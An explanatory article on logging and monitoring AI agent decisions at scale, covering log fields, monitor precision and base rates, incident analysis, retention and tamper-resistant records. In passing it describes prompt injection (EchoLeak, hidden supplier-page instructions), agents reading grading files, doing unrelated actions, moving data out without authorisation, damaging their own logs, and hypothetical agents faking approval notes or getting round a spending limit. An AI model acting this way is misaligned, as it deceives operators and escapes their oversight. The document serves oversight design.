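# Logging and monitoring AI agent decisions across many deployments

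## What a decision log is and what many runs can show

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command shell or another program's interface (an API). Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle purchases, and one operator may start the same agent thousands or millions of times. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. Logging means recording what happens in runs. Monitoring means examining runs or their records for failures and misuse, some of which can be found only by comparing many runs.

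Operators monitor agents in use because tests before release leave gaps. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that developers test mostly in controlled settings, and that an AI system can behave differently on the same input. One good run is therefore weak evidence about later runs. Normal behaviour, or the behaviour the operator is looking for, can also change over time, which is called drift. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the problems that practitioners have not solved.

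### One run and the records it leaves

For ordinary computing, the NIST draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's computing assets, with each entry describing one event. An agent can leave two kinds of record. The transcript is the full text of the run, including the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and the model's written reasoning where the operator has access to it. A decision record is a structured entry for one action, with the context needed to interpret it.

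A hypothetical purchasing agent reads a firm's email, queries a database of suppliers and budgets, and places orders. It may spend up to $2,000 per order without a person's approval. An office manager writes that she wants eight chairs by Friday.

| Step | In the transcript | In the decision record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the email | The manager's whole message | Action: read email; thread T-88; success |
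| 2. Look up suppliers | Two offers: $205 a chair in two weeks, $240 a chair on Thursday | Action: query; table: suppliers; 2 rows |
| 3. Look up the budget | $3,100 left for this office | Action: query; table: budgets; 1 row |
| 4. Place the order | Reasoning that the cheaper chairs come too late, then the order and the supplier's reply | Action: order; supplier S-114; $1,920; limit $2,000; approval not required |
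| 5. Answer the manager | The text of the reply | Action: send email; thread T-88; success |

All five decision records also have the same contextual fields, which describe the circumstances of an action: the run number, customer account, model version, agent permissions and time.

Each column contains information the other lacks. The reason for paying $35 more per chair appears only in the transcript, while the $2,000 limit appears only in the decision record because, in this example, the ordering software enforces it and the model never receives it. Information in real logs is scattered in much the same way. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a log into inputs, the loop in which the agent acts, and outputs. They warn that even the inputs can be hard to reassemble, since the task, the software around the model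 and the model's provider each supply a part.

### Debugging, reconstruction and comparison

People use such logs for three purposes. The first is debugging a single run. If the chairs arrive at the wrong office, a developer can read the transcript and find that the agent took the address from an old email signature. Readable text is enough for this kind of debugging.

Decision logs are also used to reconstruct incidents. For example, if the finance department finds an order for 80 chairs, an investigator has to establish what the agent had read, which permissions it held, which model version was running and whether anyone approved the purchase. This requires exact times and trustworthy context, but the investigator already knows which run to examine.

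The remaining purpose is finding patterns over many runs. An analyst can't tell from a single run whether the agent has favoured more expensive suppliers since the last model update. They need the same facts about every run, in a form that a program can count and join. Scarfone and Souppaya list comparable purposes for ordinary logs: resolving operational problems, performing forensic analysis, and establishing baselines and long-term trends.

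A log that works well for debugging and reconstruction can still be nearly useless for comparison, and free text is one reason. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, searched agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find out how often the agents had refused parts of a cybersecurity exercise. The search found a few cases, but reading by hand showed that models also refused in many other words, and that the wording differed between model generations. Counts of "sorry" before and after a model update would therefore reflect differences in wording as well as in refusals.

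A fixed format helps with this only if the fields mean the same thing everywhere. "Approval not required" might mean in one firm that the amount was under the limit and in another that the firm has no limit. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, finds this problem in the tools that convert logs from different sources into a common format, where fields may still differ in meaning after conversion.

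Missing identifiers cause a different failure. If one run's log names the chair supplier and another's gives only a bank account number, a program can't match the two to show that both runs paid the same firm. A similar problem arises when one agent hands work to another. Wang and colleagues report that current tools record individual model and tool calls well but record the links between agents less consistently, and complete records of each agent's work don't by themselves show the handover.

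Operators also need logs of harmless runs, for comparison. Suppose that 40 runs drew complaints and that in 30 of them, or 75%, the agent had used a stored price list instead of asking the supplier. If the agent uses the stored list in 75% of all its runs, the list doesn't explain the complaints. If it uses the list in only 20% of all its runs, the list is worth investigating. An operator that kept logs only for the runs with complaints can't tell which is the case. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise analysts to begin by computing how common a behaviour is under each outcome, good and bad.

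These gaps are hard to repair afterwards because, as Wang and colleagues stress, later analysis cannot faithfully restore evidence that nobody captured during a run. The operator therefore has to choose which fields to record before knowing what it will want to ask. Recording everything would avoid that choice, but it takes more storage and exposes more private data.

### Four kinds of pattern

A population-level pattern is a regularity that becomes visible only when someone compares or connects many runs. Four kinds matter here, and the purchasing agent can supply an example of each:

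- A rate shifts: after a model update, the share of orders that go to the dearer supplier rises from 4% to 9%.
- Similar odd actions form a cluster: in 60 runs at unrelated firms, the agent writes "approved by manager" in the notes of an order that no manager has approved.
- Separate runs turn out to be connected: one run leaves a note in a shared database, and another run reads it and changes its order.
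- Weak signs add up for one actor: a single account places 30 orders in a month, each a few dollars below the approval limit.

Kirgis and colleagues show how comparing rates across many runs can reveal faults in a test. They studied logs from 13 AI models on a test in which the agent works as an airline's customer-service agent, querying a database and following a policy document. They looked for tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts across all the models succeeded and on which the more capable models failed relatively more often, a pattern that suggests a problem with the task. On inspection, 25 of the 50 tasks had faults, such as errors in the database or an answer key that contradicted the policy. A single failed run on one of those tasks would have looked like the agent's mistake. Once the researchers dropped the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five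 tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

*Clio* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a tool for grouping similar conversations. In real use, the tool grouped a large number of conversations, from many accounts, that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the company's rules, but the cluster led staff to investigate the accounts. They concluded that the accounts were acting in coordination and removed them. The tool groups conversations by meaning, and *Clio* reports that several of the abusive campaigns it found used formats that a search for fixed strings would have missed.

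Signs of misuse that are too weak to judge from a single interaction need a different method. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each interaction separately for harm has little evidence to tell the two apart, because each click is harmless on its own.

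The Anthropic team used a language model to reduce each interaction, which could be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, to a summary of a few hundred. Hundreds of summaries, usually from one user, could then fit into a single prompt. From these, a model wrote a report on the user's overall activity, with pointers to representative interactions that a person could check. Anthropic evaluated its own system. Its staff found 96% of a sample of the single-interaction summaries accurate enough to judge whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues assessed the user reports less exactly, describing them as "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" in practice.

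Looking for repetition can miss a problem that occurs only once. *Clio* states that the tool is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that finding nothing does not prove that nothing is there. Catching a single disastrous run requires other methods, and academic research has so far concentrated on those. All nine studies of anomaly detection in the survey by Wang and colleagues evaluate a single run or part of one. Some use earlier runs to learn what normal behaviour looks like, and a few methods elsewhere in the survey compare repeated runs of one task to locate the faulty step, but none of these methods looks for what thousands of different runs have in common.

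### What a monitor is

A monitor is any automatic method that examines runs and flags some of them. It can be a rule, a statistical model or a language model. A rule for the purchasing agent might flag every order over $1,500 to a supplier that joined the database within the last 30 days. A statistical model might estimate how many queries an order usually takes and flag the runs that take far more. A language model can compare the transcript with a written description of what to look for, so it can flag a run in which the agent's stated reason for choosing a supplier makes no sense.

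Language models make their own errors when they review transcripts. Dubois and colleagues found that a model asked to grade a transcript sometimes continues the agent's task instead, and sometimes reports content that clearly isn't there. They recommend requiring the model to cite the passage it relies on. *Transect* (2026), a paper on analysing long agent runs, states that "reliability does not establish validity". Getting the same answer from repeated checks is only partly reassuring, because a monitor can make the same mistake every time.

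A monitor can check a run while it is happening or after it ends. During the run, it can stop the chair order at step 4, but the agent has to wait for the check, which can draw only on the first three steps and the pending order. A later check can use the whole transcript and compare it with other runs, but by then the chairs have shipped.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose that a monitor examines 1,000 runs of the purchasing agent and that careful people later establish which runs were really harmful.

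| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs in which the event occurs, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The true-positive rate is the share of real events that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real events, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

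Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, three out of four flagged runs are harmless, because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. This share rises as harmful runs become rarer, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate it exactly. People have to read the flagged runs, and the number they can examine in a day is their alert budget. If the 1,000 runs are one day's work and the alert budget is 30, then 35 of the 65 flagged runs go unread.

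How much misses and false alarms matter depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare, and a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm, so the monitor should above all avoid misses. If the aim is to measure how a behaviour relates to success or failure, false alarms distort the estimate as much as misses do.

The count of four missed runs is the hardest number in the table to obtain. Reviewers who read only flagged runs will never see the missed ones, so Dubois and colleagues advise reading a sample of the unflagged runs too. Because missed runs are rare, a reviewer who picks 100 of the 935 unflagged runs at random will still find none of the four about 64% of the time.

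Grouping similar conversations can help here, because a monitor often makes similar errors on them. For each cluster of conversations, Anthropic compared its safety classifiers' flags with a separate model's ratings of how concerning the conversations were. *Clio* reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but flagged only 31% of conversations in one cluster of unrestrained role-play. The comparison uses the model's ratings as the ground truth, but those ratings can also be wrong, so a person still has to settle the disagreements.

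Coverage is the share of runs that are both recorded and examined by a monitor. If the firm actually ran its agent 1,250 times and 250 runs left no usable record, coverage is 80%. If harm was equally common in the missing runs, there were 25 harmful runs in total and the monitor caught 16, or 64%, although its true-positive rate on the runs it examined is 80%. Harm may instead be more common in the missing runs, for example if the fault that harmed the customer also stopped the logging.

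Two further measures concern time. Detection delay is the time from an event to when the operator learns of it. If the agent places a bad order on Monday, the monitor reads the transcript overnight and a reviewer opens the alert on Thursday, the delay is three days. Label delay is the time from the run to a confirmed verdict on whether it was harmful. The reviewer may suspect on Thursday that the supplier is a sham, but the firm can confirm this only after the chairs fail to arrive and the bank closes its inquiry, perhaps six weeks later. Until then, the firm can't assign the run to a column of the table, and the agent may place several thousand more orders.

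## What to record: from incident reports to log fields

An operator can count missed runs or measure a delay only if its logs contain the necessary facts. One way to choose those facts is to start from an incident and work out what an investigator would need to know to explain it, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) do in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They define an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. They borrow their method from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate error back to the working conditions and organisational practices behind it.

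Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and voluntary reports. These sources usually leave out the agent's reasoning and what it had read, so they show what harm occurred and in which sector, but seldom why it happened.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues distinguish system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, including the training data, the training method, the system prompt (standing instructions the developer adds to every use) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls). A fault in any of these can affect every run at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o model began to flatter users excessively after an update. OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may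 have combined to cause this.

Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent, such as how the user phrased the task, which tools worked, and what information reached the agent. Ezell and colleagues imagine a support agent that looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. Sometimes the order system rejects the lookup because it has received too many requests, and the agent then gives generic advice.

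Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible faults in an agent's outputs and behaviour as it carries out a task. The agent may overlook an input, misunderstand it, make a bad decision, or carry out a sound decision badly. They do not assume that agents think as people do.

Any of these kinds of cause could explain the order for 80 chairs. An update to the scaffolding may have changed the unit in the order form from single chairs to packs of ten. The supplier's web page may have contained hidden instructions for purchasing agents to multiply their orders, an attack called prompt injection. Or the agent may have taken the number from an older message in the email thread. Finance sees the same order in each case, but the repairs differ. To find out which happened, the investigator needs the scaffolding version, the exact order call, the text of the supplier's page, the whole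 email thread, and the agent's reasoning. At $240 a chair, the order also comes to $19,200, so the investigator has to find out how it got past a $2,000 limit.

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and files. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify a likely factor of each kind, but they couldn't establish whether Copilot had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

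### What developers and deployers should keep

The proposal separates what goes into an incident report from what a company keeps in case an investigator asks for it. A report should give the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. By default, the company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including filters and the code that handles tool calls. Those records should include timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and a component identifier. The company should also keep a change log for each new version.

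For each tool, Ezell and colleagues ask for the actions the agent attempted, the information it got back, the errors, how it gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after use (the contents of a shopping cart, for instance). Some of this never appears in a transcript. If an agent works in a browser, screenshots may not show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

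Most items on the list help identify only one kind of cause. Ezell and colleagues mark only these parts of the activity log as useful for all three kinds: the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as times and identifiers. The metadata takes up little storage and reveals much less than the text. The written reasoning needs more caution because it does not always match the process that produced the model's action.

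The list was designed for explaining one known incident. Comparing many incidents requires more agreement between companies, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) names a common taxonomy and a common reporting system as preconditions. The categories also have to be fine enough to distinguish causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. Coarse categories would record both as collisions with similar injuries, and the statistics would not show that the causes differed.

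### From questions to fields

Each question an investigator would ask about the chairs corresponds to a group of contextual fields. Filling in the same fields for every run makes the comparisons possible.

| Question | Fields | Pattern they make detectable | Loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which run was this, and for whom? | Run, parent run, account | Runs that started other runs; weak signs that add up for one account | Thirty orders just under the limit look unrelated |
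| What software was running? | Versions of model, prompt, tools and configuration | A rate that shifts with one particular change | The shift is visible, but nobody can tie it to a change |
| What had the agent been told and allowed? | Instructions and permissions in force | Agents at many firms overstepping the same kind of limit | A breach looks like an order under a higher limit |
| What did it do, and what came back? | Tool arguments and results | Repeated values, such as one bank account behind many suppliers | Only the number of calls remains |
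| Where did data go? | Network destinations | Many runs contacting one unfamiliar server | Uploads by a script that the agent started stay hidden |
| Did a person agree? | Approver, time, and what the approver saw | Claims of approval that nobody gave; approvals within seconds | A false "approved by manager" looks like a true one |
| How did it end? | Outcome, with the date and source of the verdict | Behaviour that is more common in failed runs | No comparison of bad runs with good ones |
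| Did a monitor examine it? | Monitor, its version, and its verdict or the reason for having none | Groups of runs that no monitor examined | Silence looks like safety |

The version fields have to identify one exact build. A label such as "latest" refers to different software on different days, so it is useless for comparing one day with another. If the log records exact versions and the server that handled each request, an operator can notice a fault sooner by breaking rates down by version and server.

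The log also needs to record the agent's permissions at the time of each action. If it names only the agent, an investigator has to look up the permissions later, when someone may have changed them. When Wang and colleagues compare logging methods, they count an agent's identity as permission information only if the log also contains whatever determines whether the action is allowed.

Network destinations and tool arguments matter most for runs that have no common parent. If two such runs use the same file or database, an analyst can connect them through its name.

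### One complete decision record

This is the full record for step 4 of the purchasing agent's run, in which it orders the eight chairs.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | 4 of run 5521 |
| Time | 9 November 2026, 10:14:07 to 10:14:09 UTC |
| Parent run | None; an incoming email started the run |
| Account | Customer C-310, user U-17 |
| Model version | Build of 28 October 2026 |
| Prompt version | Purchasing prompt 14 |
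| Tool version | Order tool 3.2; quantity unit: single items |
| Configuration | Settings file 88 |
| Instructions | Email thread T-88; full text in transcript 5521 |
| Permissions | Orders up to $2,000 without approval; policy 6 |
| Credential | Purchasing service account, by name only |
| Action | Place order |
| Arguments | Supplier S-114; 8 chairs at $240; total $1,920; payee account P-907; delivery Thursday |
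| Result | Accepted; supplier's order number 70118 |
| Network destination | Order server of supplier S-114 |
| Human approval | Not required: total below limit |
| Outcome | Pending at 10:14:09 |
| Monitor 1 | New-supplier rule, version 5: examined, no alert |
| Monitor 2 | Transcript reader, version 2: not yet examined |
| Written by | Ordering software and network gateway |

Several of these values are there so that no cell is left empty. A blank could mean "not required", "pending", "not yet examined" or a fault in the logging. When the chairs arrive, or fail to arrive, the software adds a new record with the outcome and its date and leaves the old one unchanged. An analyst can then reconstruct what the firm knew on any given day, which is needed to measure label delay.

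Recording the quantity unit would have exposed the pack-of-ten fault. The order form would still show a quantity of 8 and a total of $1,920 after the unit changed, so the limit would not stop the order. An analyst who groups records by tool version would find that deliveries were ten times too large starting with one version. The record points to the transcript for the agent's reasoning.

### Conventions, official guidance and law

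A company that starts logging today will probably first encounter OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for records of what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for a call in which a model generates a response or requests a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists attributes for each agent's name and unique identifier. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes another span for creating an agent.

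These conventions cover much of the first two rows of the table of fields, and the links between spans help to reconstruct the order of events. However, Greptime notes that the software captures prompts and responses only if someone explicitly enables this. A firm that uses the standard tools with their default settings therefore gets model names, timings and token counts, but not the text it would need to find 60 false notes about a manager's approval. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists prompts, outputs, tool calls and retrieval queries among the minimum that organisations should retain.

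The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have the status "Development", and under them existing logging software should keep emitting the older version by default. Two agents in one firm can therefore use different names for the same fact, so it's worth recording the convention's version in a separate field. OpenObserve, a maker of monitoring software, considers the core attributes for chat ready for production use and those for agents still unsettled. Firms can add their own attributes for permissions or approvals, but the names won't match those used by other firms.

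The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set out ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

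Applying that definition requires two groups of fields. The instructions and permissions in force show what the operator asked for, and the tool results show whether an attacker's text reached the agent. If hidden text on the supplier's page caused the order for 80 chairs, the agencies would count the action as instructed, but if the agent got around the spending limit unprompted, the same order could be a control incident.

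Some of the practices would also produce the needed data. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend routing network access through a monitored gateway, which can record destinations, and opening a channel for affected outsiders to send reports, which can supply data on outcomes. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also ask operators to preserve model weights and environments as far as an investigation needs them. Log fields can't replace the preserved weights and environments. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop of more than 400 people raised the difficulty of reproducing an incident when an AI system gives different outputs under similar conditions.

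The EU AI Act of 2024 requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that buys office chairs would normally fall outside this class. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out the fields from the purposes that Article 12 sets.

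Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety legislation.

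### When no alert means no record

A case at Anthropic shows what can happen without the last field in the table. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the case, drawing on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, this protection was missing on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

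The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so traffic that should have raised a flag "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* specifies that the missing log was the one for the classifiers' alerts. The transcripts survived. Anyone who checked the alerts for these platforms during those eleven months would have found none, the same result as if none of the 50,000 people had asked a dangerous question.

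An operator can notice such a silence more easily when alerts are normally frequent. The monitor in the earlier example flags 6.5% of the purchasing agent's runs. If it were working properly, it would go 100 runs without a flag only about once in 800 tries, so that silence would suggest a fault. A working monitor that flags one run in a million stays silent through 100,000 runs about 90% of the time. For the rarest and worst events, an operator therefore can't tell from the alert log whether the monitor is running.

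An independent count of runs can reveal gaps in monitoring. The operator takes the list of runs from a system separate from monitoring, such as billing, and checks that every run has a verdict, even if that verdict is "examined, no alert". On the contractor platforms, millions of exchanges would have had no verdict. The operator can also send test cases that should trigger an alert through every route people use to reach the model. The Vanguard USA reports that NIST, NSA and CISA treat the loss of monitoring as a serious event in its own right. They say operators should have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering, and should confirm that monitors and logging work before restarting agents.

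Anthropic could partly make up for the fault because it still had the text of the messages. It ran a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to obtain harmful answers. Staff read the 62, plus 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Neither The Next Web nor Clubic mentions a sample of unflagged transcripts, so the number of cases that Sonnet 5 missed is unknown. The results suggest that a simple count of alerts per platform might have revealed the fault early, since people were deliberately testing the models there and no alert ever arrived. Anthropic concluded that similar faults had become more likely.

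### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

In that case an ordinary setting stopped the records, but an agent can also leave them incomplete. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that the usual log of an agent's run contains only what the agent reports about itself, and records nothing smaller than a single action. If the agent starts a script that reads the user's secret keys and uploads them, the log shows one command, but not the files or the server that received them. Such a log is good evidence only while the agent cooperates, and an agent that can write to its own log can also damage it by accident, for instance while clearing disk space. Agents have already moved data through public file-sharing services without authorisation, according to OpenAI disclosures that began in September 2026 and that Bühler and colleagues cite.

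Wang and colleagues distinguish between recording inside the agent's program and recording at a boundary, such as a network gateway or the tool itself. Software inside the program has direct access to prompts, reasoning and other details. A recorder at a boundary captures only what crosses it but does not depend on the agent's program. AgentSpy works at the boundary with the operating system. It runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the network traffic and every request to the operating system from the agent and any program it starts.

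Bühler and colleagues ran a coding agent three times on each of 77 tasks. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% and read the files used for grading in 7%. A log of outcomes alone would have recorded only successes for these tasks. In a separate security test, fixed rules applied to the recorded requests detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. But 50 runs are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of runs would still raise no false alarms in 50 runs about 8% of the time.

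An outside recorder also misses some information. It can record that the purchasing agent contacted supplier S-114, but not why. When a tool runs on another company's server, it records the connection but not what the server did. Operators therefore need both the outside record and the agent's own log, joined by run number and time. A connection in the gateway's log with no matching entry in the agent's log is enough to justify an alert.

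Records also need protection after they are stored. The agent's credentials should not let it add records directly or delete them. Many systems also use hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes completely if the data changes at all. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old record breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. The chain reveals that someone removed the most recent records only if a separate system regularly saves the latest hash, and it doesn't show whether a record was accurate when it was written.

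### Retention against privacy, cost and breaches

Everything so far is a reason to keep more. If the transcripts from the contractor platforms had been deleted after 30 days, Anthropic could have examined only roughly the last of the eleven months. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum would have covered only about half of them.

The people in the transcripts have reasons to want less recorded. The office manager's email thread may mention a colleague's illness, and a single breach of the store would expose every customer's threads. Coding agents can expose even more. lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes a notice in which Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models and promises to use the data only for safety. One commenter objects that all traffic from a coding agent is basically the user's entire codebase,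 and that promising deletion "in almost all cases" lets the company keep it longer.

Storing full transcripts costs less than having a language model read them. A transcript of 250,000 tokens takes up about one megabyte, so a million such runs a day produce about a terabyte. A language model would have to process 250 billion tokens to read each day's transcripts, and process them again for each new question. Decision records are far smaller, and a program can count them without a language model.

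Operators can reduce the exposure in several ways, each of which permanently removes some patterns from the logs. Redaction deletes names, addresses or account numbers before storage. If the software deletes the payee's account number, analysts cannot later discover that twelve suppliers share one bank account. If it deletes the text of emails and web pages, analysts who learn of a new kind of prompt injection in March cannot search February's runs for it.

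If a log stores hashes instead of account numbers, equal numbers still produce equal hashes, so an analyst can find a shared account without seeing its number. But hashing hides similarity. Misspelled supplier names no longer resemble each other, and a hashed amount can't show that an order was a few dollars under the limit. Storing the amount as a range, such as $1,900 to $2,000, would preserve that last pattern. Plain hashes also protect short values poorly, because a thief can compute the hash of every possible account number and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this. But if each customer has a different key, nobody can match values between customers to find an account used to defraud many firms a little at a time.

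Tiered retention keeps different records for different periods, such as full transcripts for 30 days and decision records for two years. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the company can extend for investigations, with longer periods where agents handle money or can reach weapon-related content. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was 30 days by default and up to two years for detected violations. After the transcripts expire, the operator can still count orders per account but can't answer new questions about wording or reasoning. Summaries without personal details can be kept longer, but they contain only what their author chose to include.

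If an operator extends retention only when a monitor detects a violation, the transcripts that most need a second look expire on schedule wherever the monitor is off. Keeping a random sample of all transcripts for longer helps with common behaviour but much less with rare harm. If 20 runs in a million are harmful and the operator keeps 1% of the transcripts, the sample has about an 18% chance of containing any of the 20.

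Some customers also have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict eligibility rules to exclude likely misusers. Without such rules, people planning misuse would have a reason to seek these agreements, so the runs missing from the logs would not be a random sample.

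## Network intrusion detection: rare events and false alarms

Complete records are of little use if nobody can find the harmful runs in them. Computer security teams have had this problem since the 1980s, when shared computers began producing more log entries than staff could read, nearly all of them about harmless activity.

### Denning's model of abnormal use

Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* starts from the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally. Her model uses audit records, which log each action along with the user, the object acted on (such as a file), any error, the resources used and the time. From past records, a program builds a profile of each user's normal behaviour, such as how often they mistype their password, and then reports departures from it. Security researchers call this anomaly detection.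 The main alternative is to look for signatures, which are descriptions of known kinds of attack. Anomaly detection might notice a new kind of attack that has no signature yet.

One of Denning's tests flags any measurement that lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its past average. For any distribution, at most 1/d² of values lie more than d standard deviations from the mean (Chebyshev's inequality), so with a limit of four standard deviations, at most 6.25% of normal values trigger the test. Applied to a million records a day, the test could raise up to 62,500 false alarms daily. The actual rate is usually much lower, but Denning left open whether a program could separate anomalies caused by intruders from those with other causes.

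### Bayes' rule for rare events

Twelve years later, Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how few false alarms a useful detector can afford. The calculation needs only the quantities from the earlier table of 1,000 purchasing runs. Let b be the base rate, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Of N runs, N × b are harmful, and the monitor flags N × b × t of them. The other N × (1 − b) runs are harmless, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the flagged harmful runs by all flagged runs gives the precision, and N cancels out:

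precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag. For the 1,000 purchasing runs, it gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%, the same result as counting.

Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million audit records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. The journal version of 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives a precision of 66% for a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

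Counting events gives the same figure. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. The detector raises two true alarms and, on average, one false one, so two in three alarms are real. With a more realistic true-positive rate of 70%, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day, and even with perfect detection only about 2% of its alarms are real.

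People often overlook this because they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

### A million agent runs a day

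Suppose an operator runs its agents a million times a day and ten runs are harmful. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless runs. Its precision is 0.9%, so a reviewer reads about 112 flagged runs to find each harmful one. The table varies one quantity at a time.

| Change | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
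|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Every harmful run caught | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Only 45% of harmful runs caught | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 harmful runs a day | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Ten million runs a day, still ten harmful | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| False-positive rate of 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| False-positive rate of 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Raising the true-positive rate helps little, since even perfect detection would raise precision by only about a tenth. The operator can't choose the base rate, which falls if harmless use grows faster than misuse. To raise precision substantially, the operator therefore has to lower the false-positive rate. For half of the flagged runs to be harmful, the monitor can flag only nine harmless runs a day, or nine in a million.

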